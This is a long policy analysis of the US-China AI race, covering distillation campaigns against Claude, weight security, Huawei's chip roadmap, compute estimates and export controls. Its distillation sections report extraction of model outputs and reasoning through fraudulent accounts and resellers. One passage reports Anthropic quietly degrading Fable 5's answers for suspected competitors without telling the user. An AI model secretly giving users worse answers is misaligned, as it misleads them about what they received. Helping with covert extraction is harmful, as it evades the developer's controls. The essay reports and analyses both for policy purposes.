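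AI companies spend money on developing better models partly because they can charge more while no competitor has one as good. If progress levelled off, competitors would catch up within months, and prices would fall towards the cost of running the models. AI companies would also need less compute for research, which uses a large share of their chips. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of AI agents in October 2026 was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, about four times the figure for mid-August. Much of that demand depends on the belief that research will keep producing better models.

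Most funding for American AI is now private. Segal puts private investment in the United States at more than $109 billion in 2024, compared with about $3.3 billion in federal spending on non-defence AI research and development in fiscal year 2025. In February 2026, researchers at OpenAI thought it plausible that private spending on advanced AI had passed the military research budgets of nearly every country. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public in what The Rundown AI called the biggest offering ever, so shifts in stock market sentiment can now directly affect a frontier laboratory.

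The telecoms bust of 2001 and 2002 is a useful comparison. American companies laid enormous amounts of optical fibre in the late 1990s, encouraged by a popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. At that rate, traffic would have grown more than twelvefold a year, but it was only about doubling. The internet kept growing after the crash, but not fast enough to save the companies that had borrowed to build for it. Global Crossing and WorldCom both went bankrupt in 2002. Investors who correctly expect a technology to grow can still lose their money if they overestimate how fast it will grow.

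The fibre stayed in the ground, and later internet companies used it cheaply. AI chips would be less useful to later companies because they lose much of their value within a few years as better ones appear, though buildings and power connections last longer. Ownership could also become a problem. A Hong Kong company, Hutchison Whampoa, tried to buy into Global Crossing after the bankruptcy but withdrew in 2003 because of American security objections. For World Two, Sullivan and Feldman would similarly stop China from buying the intellectual property of failed AI companies. Their advice applies at least as well to World Five, where China is racing and would have more use for that property.

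A government could respond to a bust by spending more on research when private companies spend less. Research teams are hard to rebuild once they have scattered, and chips and staff would be cheaper in a slump. But public money could not replace private money at anything like today's scale. On Segal's figures, a fall of only 10% in private investment would remove about $11 billion, and the federal budget for non-defence AI research would have to more than quadruple to replace it.

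Public support would also be hard to time. It would keep valuable work going if investors had panicked too early, but if they had left because the technology had matured, it would fund research with little left to find. Officials would know no more than investors about how much progress remained, and probably less, because the laboratories hold most of the evidence. Congress also tends to move slowly, so the money might arrive after the teams had broken up. Congress could agree in advance on a modest fund that pays out when private research spending falls sharply, and restrict it to things that would be useful whether or not progress levels off, such as university posts and shared computing centres. A fund that also promised to rescue the companies would encourage them to overbuild.

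## How hard it is to copy a model and the know-how behind it

The strategy's second premise is that a rival's advance is slow and expensive to match. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the American frontier for most of the time since 2023, which seems to count against this premise. But a company can catch up in several ways. It can take a finished model, train its own model to imitate another company's, or learn to build frontier models and go on to build the next one.

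People can copy a model without understanding how its developer made it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and people with access can leak a restricted one. In 2023, someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA about a week after Meta began sharing them with selected researchers. A copy works as well as the original, but it doesn't come with the know-how to build the next model. A thief would catch up immediately, then fall behind again when the victim built a better model. If AI progress levelled off, a stolen model would keep its value for much longer.

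### How distillation works

Developers call the stronger model in distillation the "teacher" and the weaker one the "student". CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank on national security, describes how developers use a teacher at several stages of training. Put in order, the process looks like this:

1. The developer collects prompts that call for the skills it wants, such as programming problems.
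2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with the reasoning behind them if it can get it.
3. It removes duplicates and mistakes, sometimes with the teacher's help.
4. It trains the student to predict the saved text, one word or piece of a word at a time.
5. It has the student attempt new tasks and rewards it for success. The teacher can grade attempts that are too complicated for a simple automatic check.

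In the original form of distillation, the student model learns from the probabilities the teacher model assigns to every possible next word. Training minimises −Σ q(w) log p(w), where q(w) is the teacher's probability for the word w and p(w) is the student's. Someone using a closed model over the internet usually sees only the word the teacher picked. If the teacher gives one word a probability of 60% and another 40%, a single answer doesn't show those probabilities, so the student learns less from it.

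The teacher's reasoning is especially useful, and many American companies hide it or show only a summary. According to the Chinese financial journalist 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, Anthropic trained one student on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries. The summaries still produced a capable student, which scored 71.8% on a standard programming test, compared with 80.4% for the student trained on the full reasoning.

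A copy tends to match its teacher better on common tasks than on rare ones because it has seen more examples of the common ones. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that developers typically use about a million prompts for the imitation stage. If one request in 100,000 involves a certain kind of problem, a million random requests would contain only about ten examples. A developer can write more prompts for a rare skill only if it has thought of that skill. On the hardest problems, the teacher is often wrong, and the developer may be unable to tell which answers to keep.

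Small differences in error rate matter more on long tasks. Suppose the teacher makes a fatal mistake on 0.1% of steps and the student on 1%. On a five-step task, the teacher succeeds 99.5% of the time and the student 95%. On a 100-step task, the teacher succeeds 90% of the time (0.999^100) and the student only 37% (0.99^100). Real models can often recover from mistakes, so the true difference may be smaller. The student can learn to recover by practising on its own attempts, but that takes a lot of compute.

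The pattern appears in tests of Chinese models, which do relatively well on programming and science and worse on abstract puzzles. CNAS points out that distillation would explain this, but so would Chinese companies choosing to focus on skills that customers pay for.

### The allegations of 2026

OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and collected outputs to train a competing model, according to the Center for Data Innovation. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of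 which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

Anthropic reported much larger numbers in September. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives the figures for five companies, over periods of different lengths:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
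|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The daily averages are a rough guide, since a short burst may not be typical. The counts also come from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check them. China's Ministry of Commerce called the American government's accusations "groundless and legally unsound".

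The US government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They called distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models.

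Some details are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

### How much distillation contributes

Nobody has measured how much distillation helps. CNAS, which considers it a strategic threat, explains that a clean test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. This would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data. CNAS argues that Chinese companies would be making a remarkable mistake if they put so much effort into distillation and it didn't help. That is a good reason to think it helps, but a company might do it even to save a few weeks or some compute.

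In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert estimated that the exchanges Anthropic reported in February came to 150 to 400 billion tokens, the words and pieces of words that models process. CNAS says that even a third of that total would be larger "by orders of magnitude" than the 6.4 billion tokens DeepSeek is thought to have used for the imitation stage of R1, but a third would actually be 8 to 21 times as large. DeepSeek's own 150,000 exchanges would come to only 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, assuming the same number of tokens per exchange.

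Lambert doubts that distillation is a crucial factor. Imitating another model is only the start of post-training, and much work remains before a model can compete with the best Chinese ones. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and its outputs sometimes make a student worse. In reinforcement learning, a model has to learn mainly from its own attempts, and generating them takes most of the compute. Distillation should therefore matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

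Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, similarly points out that DeepSeek's models were among China's best even though Anthropic had traced few exchanges to it. Anthropic later counted 12.1 million in two weeks, which weakens the example, but those exchanges took place in July and can't have helped V4 Pro, which DeepSeek released in April. DeepSeek may also have distilled other companies' models, or used Claude without Anthropic noticing. On this evidence, distillation is probably a useful shortcut, and the agencies exaggerate when they call it the core of Chinese development.

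### Why jet engines are hard to copy

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that the growing complexity of weapons has largely removed the "advantage of backwardness". Scholars of international relations have often assumed that rising powers have this advantage because they can use other countries' research without paying for it and so catch up quickly. Before the First World War, Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. A century later, China struggled to match American stealth fighters, despite the internet, global supply chains and extensive spying.

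Complex machines are harder to copy because their parts affect one another. A machine with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs that might interfere with each other, and one with 10,000 parts has about 50 million. Engineers discover many of these problems only by building and testing. Part of what they learn is tacit knowledge, unwritten know-how that is held by people and teams and is hard to transfer. In War on the Rocks, Andrea and Mauro Gilli quote former Defense Secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors as saying that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

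A fighter's jet engine is hard to copy, even for a rival who has one. The gas that drives its turbine is hotter than the melting point of the metal blades. Manufacturers grow each blade as a single crystal, so that it has no internal boundaries where it might fail, and cool it with air through tiny channels. A rival who cuts open a blade can measure its shape and analyse the alloy, but can't see how the manufacturer controlled the furnace or what went wrong in earlier batches. Gilli and Gilli (2019) point out in *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* that a country that steals designs still has to go through a long and expensive process of trial and error.

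China began developing its WS-10 fighter engine in the 1980s and later bought Russian fighters whose engines it could examine. Even so, its J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017 with Russian engines. China has since fitted its own engines, so copying was possible but took about three decades.

### Whether AI resembles a jet engine

Building a frontier model also takes trial and error that the finished product doesn't reveal. Developers have to choose the mix of training data, keep tens of thousands of chips working together and design tasks for reinforcement learning. At the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs took less than a quarter of research compute. They would have taken nearly all of it if the companies could simply follow a published recipe, so the figure suggests that even followers have to experiment a lot.

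But the differences from a jet engine are larger. Copying software costs almost nothing, and a small training experiment may take days, while a new engine part can take years to develop and test. Chinese companies also publish their methods in detail, so each can learn from the others. American companies are more secretive, but their researchers change jobs often, and California, where most of the leading laboratories are based, doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Researchers who move take their tacit knowledge with them. Moving between American companies is much easier than moving to China, so these job changes spread know-how more within the country than out of it.

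China has plenty of know-how of its own. In a sample of papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, 41% of the authors worked in China and 34% in the United States, according to EconoTimes. The sample doesn't represent everyone who works in AI, and it is weak evidence of who can train a frontier model. But Lambert considers Chinese companies' reinforcement learning systems excellent, despite their shortage of chips. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, credits DeepSeek R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning and regards Moonshot's work on teams of AI agents as homegrown. He expects that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

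Falling costs help followers more than leaders. Better methods and chips make it cheaper each year to reach a given level of capability, while reaching a new level keeps getting more expensive. CNAS cites a projection that a single frontier training run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. DeepSeek's much-quoted figure of $5.6 million for V3 covered only the final run, not the research that made it possible. The American agencies also object that the figure leaves out the true cost of distilled data.

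AI know-how is therefore harder to copy than a published recipe but much easier to copy than a jet engine. A follower needs skilled people, many experiments and a lot of compute. China already has the people, and copying takes it months rather than the decades it took with the jet engine.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, 37 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model at the time. In blind tests reported in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), developers preferred its web page code to that of every leading American model. scaling01 found that it matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. But on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, it did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

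The White House accused Moonshot of building a sophisticated platform to copy Fable while evading detection, and the three agencies later said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have affected K3. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one distillation campaign that used a Fable or Mythos-class model. The agencies and Lambert could both be partly right. Five weeks is long enough to collect data and use it late in post-training, but probably too short to explain the general strength of such a large model. Moonshot could have learned from older American models for much longer, though.

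If Moonshot relied heavily on distillation, better defences would slow its next models. If it did most of the work itself, better defences would change little, because it already has much of the know-how that is hard to acquire according to premise 2. Either way, other people could download Kimi K3, which matched the American frontier of about five months earlier. Kimi K3 was not a lucky exception, since Moonshot followed it with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October.

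Kimi K3 therefore makes it hard to believe that American know-how alone can keep an advance exclusive for years. It doesn't fully refute the view that models are hard to copy, because Sullivan and Feldman also count hardware as an obstacle. Matching the previous frontier is also easier than setting a new one, because a follower knows what is possible and which directions worked. Chinese companies have yet to show that they could keep up the same pace without American companies ahead of them. Kimi K3's price of about $12 per million tokens, close to that of Anthropic's mid-tier models, suggests that matching the frontier wasn't especially cheap either.

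### Protecting weights and secrets

Security can make copying slower. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes. A thief who could send only one megabit per second out of the data centre without being noticed would need about 260 days to copy it, but at 100 megabits per second the copy would take less than three days. Limits on outgoing data are less useful against an employee who can carry out a disk, and they can't stop employees from taking ideas with them when they leave. American companies have invested heavily in protecting weights from hackers and insiders, but CNAS notes that distillation gets around these defences because it needs only the model's answers.

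Anthropic has made distillation harder too. It limits access to Claude's reasoning, blocks attempts to extract it and has banned tens of thousands of accounts. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that these measures have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. The remaining data might still be enough to be useful. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were as long as Lambert assumed for the earlier ones, they contained 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, and a 90 to 99% cut would leave 15 to 380 billion. Olmo 3, an open American model that Lambert worked on, used about 20 billion tokens for its imitation stage.

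Distillers can also switch to a less protected model or reach Claude through another company. Amazon, for example, promises customers who use Claude on its cloud that it won't share their prompts or Claude's answers with Anthropic. If Chinese progress still slows in 2027, that will be some of the best evidence yet that distillation mattered.

The law offers limited protection against distillation. Sokhansanj argues that distillation is unlikely to count as theft of trade secrets, because ordinary customers can see the same outputs. In July he also saw no evidence that distillers had obtained full hidden reasoning, but Anthropic's October figures on extracted reasoning weaken that part of his argument. He would rather prosecute the use of false accounts to get around a ban, since that targets fraud without giving AI companies ownership of everything their models write.

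These protections have drawbacks for Anthropic and for legitimate users. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue, and some developers had to change their software. In June, Anthropic also announced that Fable 5 would become less effective, without notifying the user, when someone used it to develop competing models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026) believed it was the first time the company had announced hidden interventions of this kind. A researcher who gets a poor answer may not know whether the model has reached its limit or Anthropic has restricted it.

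A broad crackdown would do more harm. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert points out that Olmo and Nvidia's Nemotron models both rely on distillation, in Nemotron's case largely from Chinese open-weight models. Rules that made such work legally risky would hurt universities and small American companies, while Chinese companies would probably carry on distilling. He also relays the investor Kevin Xu's argument that cutting China off could backfire. Companies that depend on copying may never learn to lead, so forcing them to stop might give the United States a short-term advantage but China a stronger industry later. If Xu is right, blocking distillation would do less for a strategy meant to last decades than for a short-term one.

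## How hard it is to match American computing power

With the help of American know-how, Chinese companies stay only a few months behind, but China is much further behind in hardware. The most powerful AI chip from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, does about half as much arithmetic per second as a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

### From chip design to data centre

An AI chip has two main parts. The logic die is a piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies beside it, stores data and supplies it fast enough to keep the logic die busy. Making and using these chips takes a chain of companies in several countries. The information here on China's position at each step comes from a 2026 study of Huawei by Epoch AI.

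| Step | What happens | Leading companies | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers lay out the circuits and write the software that programmers use | Nvidia, Google | Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's |
| Lithography | Machines print the circuits with light | ASML (Netherlands) | Export controls keep out the most advanced machines, and Chinese ones are unlikely before 2030 |
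| Foundry | A factory turns silicon wafers into logic dies | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC fits half as many transistors into the same area |
| HBM | A factory makes memory dies and stacks them | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | CXMT and XMC have only begun to expand production and are two generations behind |
| Packaging | A factory joins logic and memory in one device | TSMC | A relative strength, after decades of assembly work for foreign firms |
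| Data centre | Operators link, power and cool thousands of chips | Google, Microsoft, Amazon | Huawei links more chips together to make up for weaker ones |

Lithography and memory hold China back most. Without the best lithography machines, SMIC has to print its finest patterns in several passes, which is slower and causes more errors. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than a 5-nanometre-class process this decade, while TSMC plans to reach 1.6 nanometres by 2028.

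A designer can make up for less densely packed transistors with a bigger die, but a bigger die is more likely to contain a flaw. If flaws are spread evenly, the share of good dies, meaning those without a flaw, is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of flaws per square millimetre and A is the die's area. A process that gives 70% good dies for a 137 mm² phone chip would give only 12% for an 800 mm² AI die. For its 2026 chip, Huawei replaced two dies of about 665 mm² with two of about 400 mm². At the same rate of flaws, that would raise the share of good dies from 18% to 35%.

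### Huawei's plans to 2031

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are nearly seven times as powerful on average. In total computing power, Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s, just under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

Only about 240,000 of Huawei's roughly 1.5 million chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 430,000 use Samsung memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, and 80,000 use newly smuggled memory. The remaining 750,000 use a slower type of memory that Chinese factories can already make in volume. The Samsung stockpile will probably run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would be around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

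The 1% figure excludes chips with slower memory. Including them would raise Huawei's all-Chinese output in 2026 to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's. Slower memory matters less for processing a user's request than for generating the answer, so these chips are useful for the first task. Huawei's published plans don't include more of them, but that could change if HBM stayed scarce.

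By 2028, Huawei's main problem should shift from memory to the chips themselves. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's. Together, these ratios make the gap in computing power nearly 200 times. Epoch AI expects them to be 11 and 9 in 2028, which would narrow the gap to about 100 times.

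Huawei plans to double its chips' performance in each of the next two generations. Because SMIC's next process adds only about 20% to transistor density, most of the gain has to come from putting more silicon in each package. Even if Huawei succeeds, its late-2028 chip will only come close to matching one that Nvidia released in late 2024. Epoch AI therefore estimates that Huawei will remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

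Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack one logic die on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool, and plans to use the technique in an AI chip in 2030. By 2031 it hopes to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process. But a stack works only if both dies are good. At the rate of flaws in the earlier example, about half of the stacks made from phone dies would work, compared with between 1% and 2% of those made from 800 mm² dies. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic in 2028, using a much denser process.

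In the meantime, Huawei plans to connect 8,192 chips in one high-speed network, while Nvidia's standard rack connects 72. Any two chips in Nvidia's rack can communicate at full speed. In Huawei's system, data travelling between distant chips shares links that may be congested, so performance depends heavily on software that keeps related work close together. Huawei's software has a poor record on frontier training. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia.

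### What would overturn the forecast

The forecast for memory assumes that CXMT raises its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, and that Huawei gets 75% of the output at first and 65% later. A much faster expansion would help, but not enough for China to catch up. Epoch AI calculates that if China made 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and used 30% of them for HBM, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, far fewer than the nearly 100 million Nvidia is expected to produce in 2028.

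Smuggling would have to reach an implausible scale to change the result. If Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled HBM as its domestic supply in 2028, the smuggled memory would cost over $40 billion and bring Huawei's output to about 11% of Nvidia's.

Three other developments could undermine the forecast more. China could acquire or build advanced lithography machines earlier than expected, LogicFolding could work on large dies before 2030, or new methods could reduce how much memory AI needs. The last would also help Nvidia, but it would help Huawei more as long as memory is Huawei's main constraint.

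H100-equivalents measure arithmetic, but memory bandwidth often limits how fast models write answers. Huawei's output with Chinese HBM would reach 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028 when measured by bandwidth, three times its share by arithmetic. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, Huawei's best chip of 2026 offers as much bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. China is therefore closer to having enough chips to serve many users than to having enough for the largest training runs.

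A comparison of China and the United States also has to count the chips each country can use, rather than just compare Huawei with Nvidia. Other Chinese companies make AI chips, Google and Amazon design their own, and Nvidia sells to the whole world, including China.

### Counting China's chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while Google alone owned about 25%. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated that China had 2.8 million H100-equivalents (with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million), or 14% of a world total of about 20 million. *The Epoch Brief* put China's share at about 10%. The estimates differ mostly because they count different chips.

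| Estimate | China's share | Bought legally | Smuggled | Made in China | Rented abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, early April 2026 | Just over 5% | Yes | No | Huawei only | No |
| *The Epoch Brief* | About 10% | Yes | Probably | Probably Huawei only | Probably not |
| ChinaTalk | About 14% | Yes | Yes | Huawei and nine others | Yes |

ChinaTalk's figures account for most of the difference. It counts 460,000 H100-equivalents bought legally and 700,000 from Huawei, which together make up about 6% of the world total, close to the lowest estimate. It also counts 200,000 from other Chinese chipmakers, 450,000 smuggled and just over a million rented abroad. Epoch AI (2026) added smuggled chips to its ownership data on 30 April, after publishing the 5% figure. Its median estimate for smuggling, 660,000, would raise China's share to about 9%.

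The technology analyst Dan Wang's figure of a sevenfold American advantage matches *The Epoch Brief*'s shares of 72% for the United States and 10% for China. If the chips that Chinese companies rent count as Chinese, the advantage falls to about five to one. Sullivan has mentioned a Chinese share "closer to 40 percent", which is far above any of these counts. To have that share now, Chinese companies would need about 8 million H100-equivalents, around 6 million of them rented.

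Renting on that scale is unlikely, but the public evidence can't rule it out. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because cloud companies don't publish what they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk made a separate estimate from the computing that Chinese models seem to need and again got about 2.8 million, but this involved a lot of guesswork, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks.

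ChinaTalk's figure for chips inside China, 1.8 million H100-equivalents, has better support. A reader's comment under the article cites a Chinese official who put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million at the time.

### Export controls since 2022

From October 2022, companies needed a licence to ship the most advanced AI chips to China, which officials would refuse by default. The rules set limits on chip speed, and Nvidia responded by making new chips just within them. The purchase figures in this table are ChinaTalk's estimates.

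| Period | Nvidia chips on legal sale in China | Chips bought | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 and H800 | 238,000 | 155,000 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 1.5 million | 224,000 |

The first limits applied only to chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's H800 had slower connections but almost unchanged arithmetic speed, so it counts as a full H100-equivalent. The stricter limits of October 2023 covered chips like the H800. Nvidia's H20 had about 15% of the arithmetic power of its H200, but its fast memory made it good at running trained models.

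In December 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls to HBM and more chipmaking equipment. Chinese companies had bought about 13 million stacks of HBM in the months before the rule took effect, and Huawei has been using up those stacks since. In 2024 Huawei also got about $500 million worth of logic wafers from TSMC through another company. Much of Huawei's recent output is therefore better evidence of how well it evaded the controls than of what China can make alone.

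President Trump reversed course in December 2025 and allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese buyers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January put this into effect, replacing the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. The seller has to certify that American customers will not face delays and that total shipments to China will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory has to test samples, and the buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

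The limit of one half rises with American sales, so it sets no fixed ceiling. The H200 does as much arithmetic as the H100, and a million H200s would give China more compute than Huawei's entire output in 2026. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (Pensalwar, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report from November that the Commerce Department had approved H200 sales to a Chinese company called New Matrix, and treats the approval as a serious failure to vet buyers.

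### Smuggling and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. Trade records offer some support for the estimate. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports.

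A single case can shift these estimates a lot. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of an alleged plot to sell China $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips. CNAS (2025) estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Renting was easier than smuggling, because the controls restricted shipments of chips but not most remote use. A Chinese company could train a model on banned chips in a foreign company's data centre in Malaysia without importing anything. Such chips are probably useful for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in sending data over long distances. The chips in a training run have to exchange data with one another constantly, but they can all be in the same building, and the engineers can be anywhere.

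The loophole became a political scandal in November 2026. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and Nvidia customer, had sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Huang left his post on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after hearing from senior government officials. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, he said he believed that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but that Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

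The government moved to close the loophole while Huang was out of office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of smuggling, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments.

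Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, so the limit is about 760 H100s, far too few to pre-train a leading model. The limit applies to the combined total across linked data centres, which makes it harder for a customer to split a large order among several sites.

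The rule has two weak points. It exempts chips that run commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos on social media. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, has some of the largest overseas projects in ChinaTalk's count. An inspector may find it hard to tell whether a cluster is recommending videos or training a model. Officials can also approve licences case by case, so the rule's effect depends on how often they approve them. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

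Congress could write limits like these into law so that a later administration could not remove them by itself. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over remote use of controlled chips. It was still a bill when ChinaTalk argued that laws of this kind could do a lot to reveal how much compute China rents. The House has since added three other bills on chips and chipmaking machines to its annual defence bill: the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 8 December that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had backed a set of chip bills the week before, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

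### The case for controls

Supporters of export controls argue that compute is the one thing China lacks, because its models still trail American ones even though it has skilled researchers, good training methods and companies willing to spend. Epoch AI attributes much of Huawei's disadvantage to the controls, which limit the number and quality of chips it can make. Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them, and smugglers would not take the risk if Huawei's were an adequate substitute.

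CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* points out that DeepSeek's parent company, the investment fund High-Flyer, had built up an unusually large stock of chips early on. Only four other Chinese companies had as many, all of them big technology firms. If DeepSeek relied on chips like these, its success in early 2025 is weak evidence of what a Chinese company can do without them, even though it seemed to show that the export controls had failed.

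It is harder to show that export controls are the main source of the American lead. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own over 70% of the world's AI compute because they have spent more than anyone else, and most of Google's share is chips it designed itself. Without the controls, Chinese companies might have bought several times as many chips and still ended up well behind. The large American advantage in compute has also produced only a small lead in models. One reason is that final training runs use only a fraction of a lab's compute, so a country with far fewer chips can still gather enough to train a few strong models.

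### The case for sales

Nvidia and others who favour selling chips to China argue that a ban gives Huawei a protected market. Programmers who use Nvidia's chips write their code for its software, CUDA, and switching to another company's chips means rewriting and retesting much of that code. Chinese laboratories have little reason to do this while they can buy from Nvidia, but if they can't, they have to use Huawei's chips, report the faults and help to fix them. Sales also bring in money that Nvidia can spend on better chips.

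Epoch AI credits the controls with slowing Huawei but describes the same process. Frontier laboratories push chips to their limits, which shows Nvidia what to improve, and Chinese laboratories could do this for Huawei. Chinese laboratories may also share more about their models than American companies do, since they often publish their methods.

Huawei's growth seems to support the argument. In 2024 it reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. In 2025 Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips, and it overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of new AI compute after the United States stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip that April.

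But much of Huawei's growth in 2025 came from foreign dies and memory, which tighter export controls would have denied it. Beijing also wanted its own chip industry long before the American controls of 2022, and in 2025 it discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip. If Beijing sees dependence on foreign chips as a danger, it can restrict imports even when Washington allows the sales.

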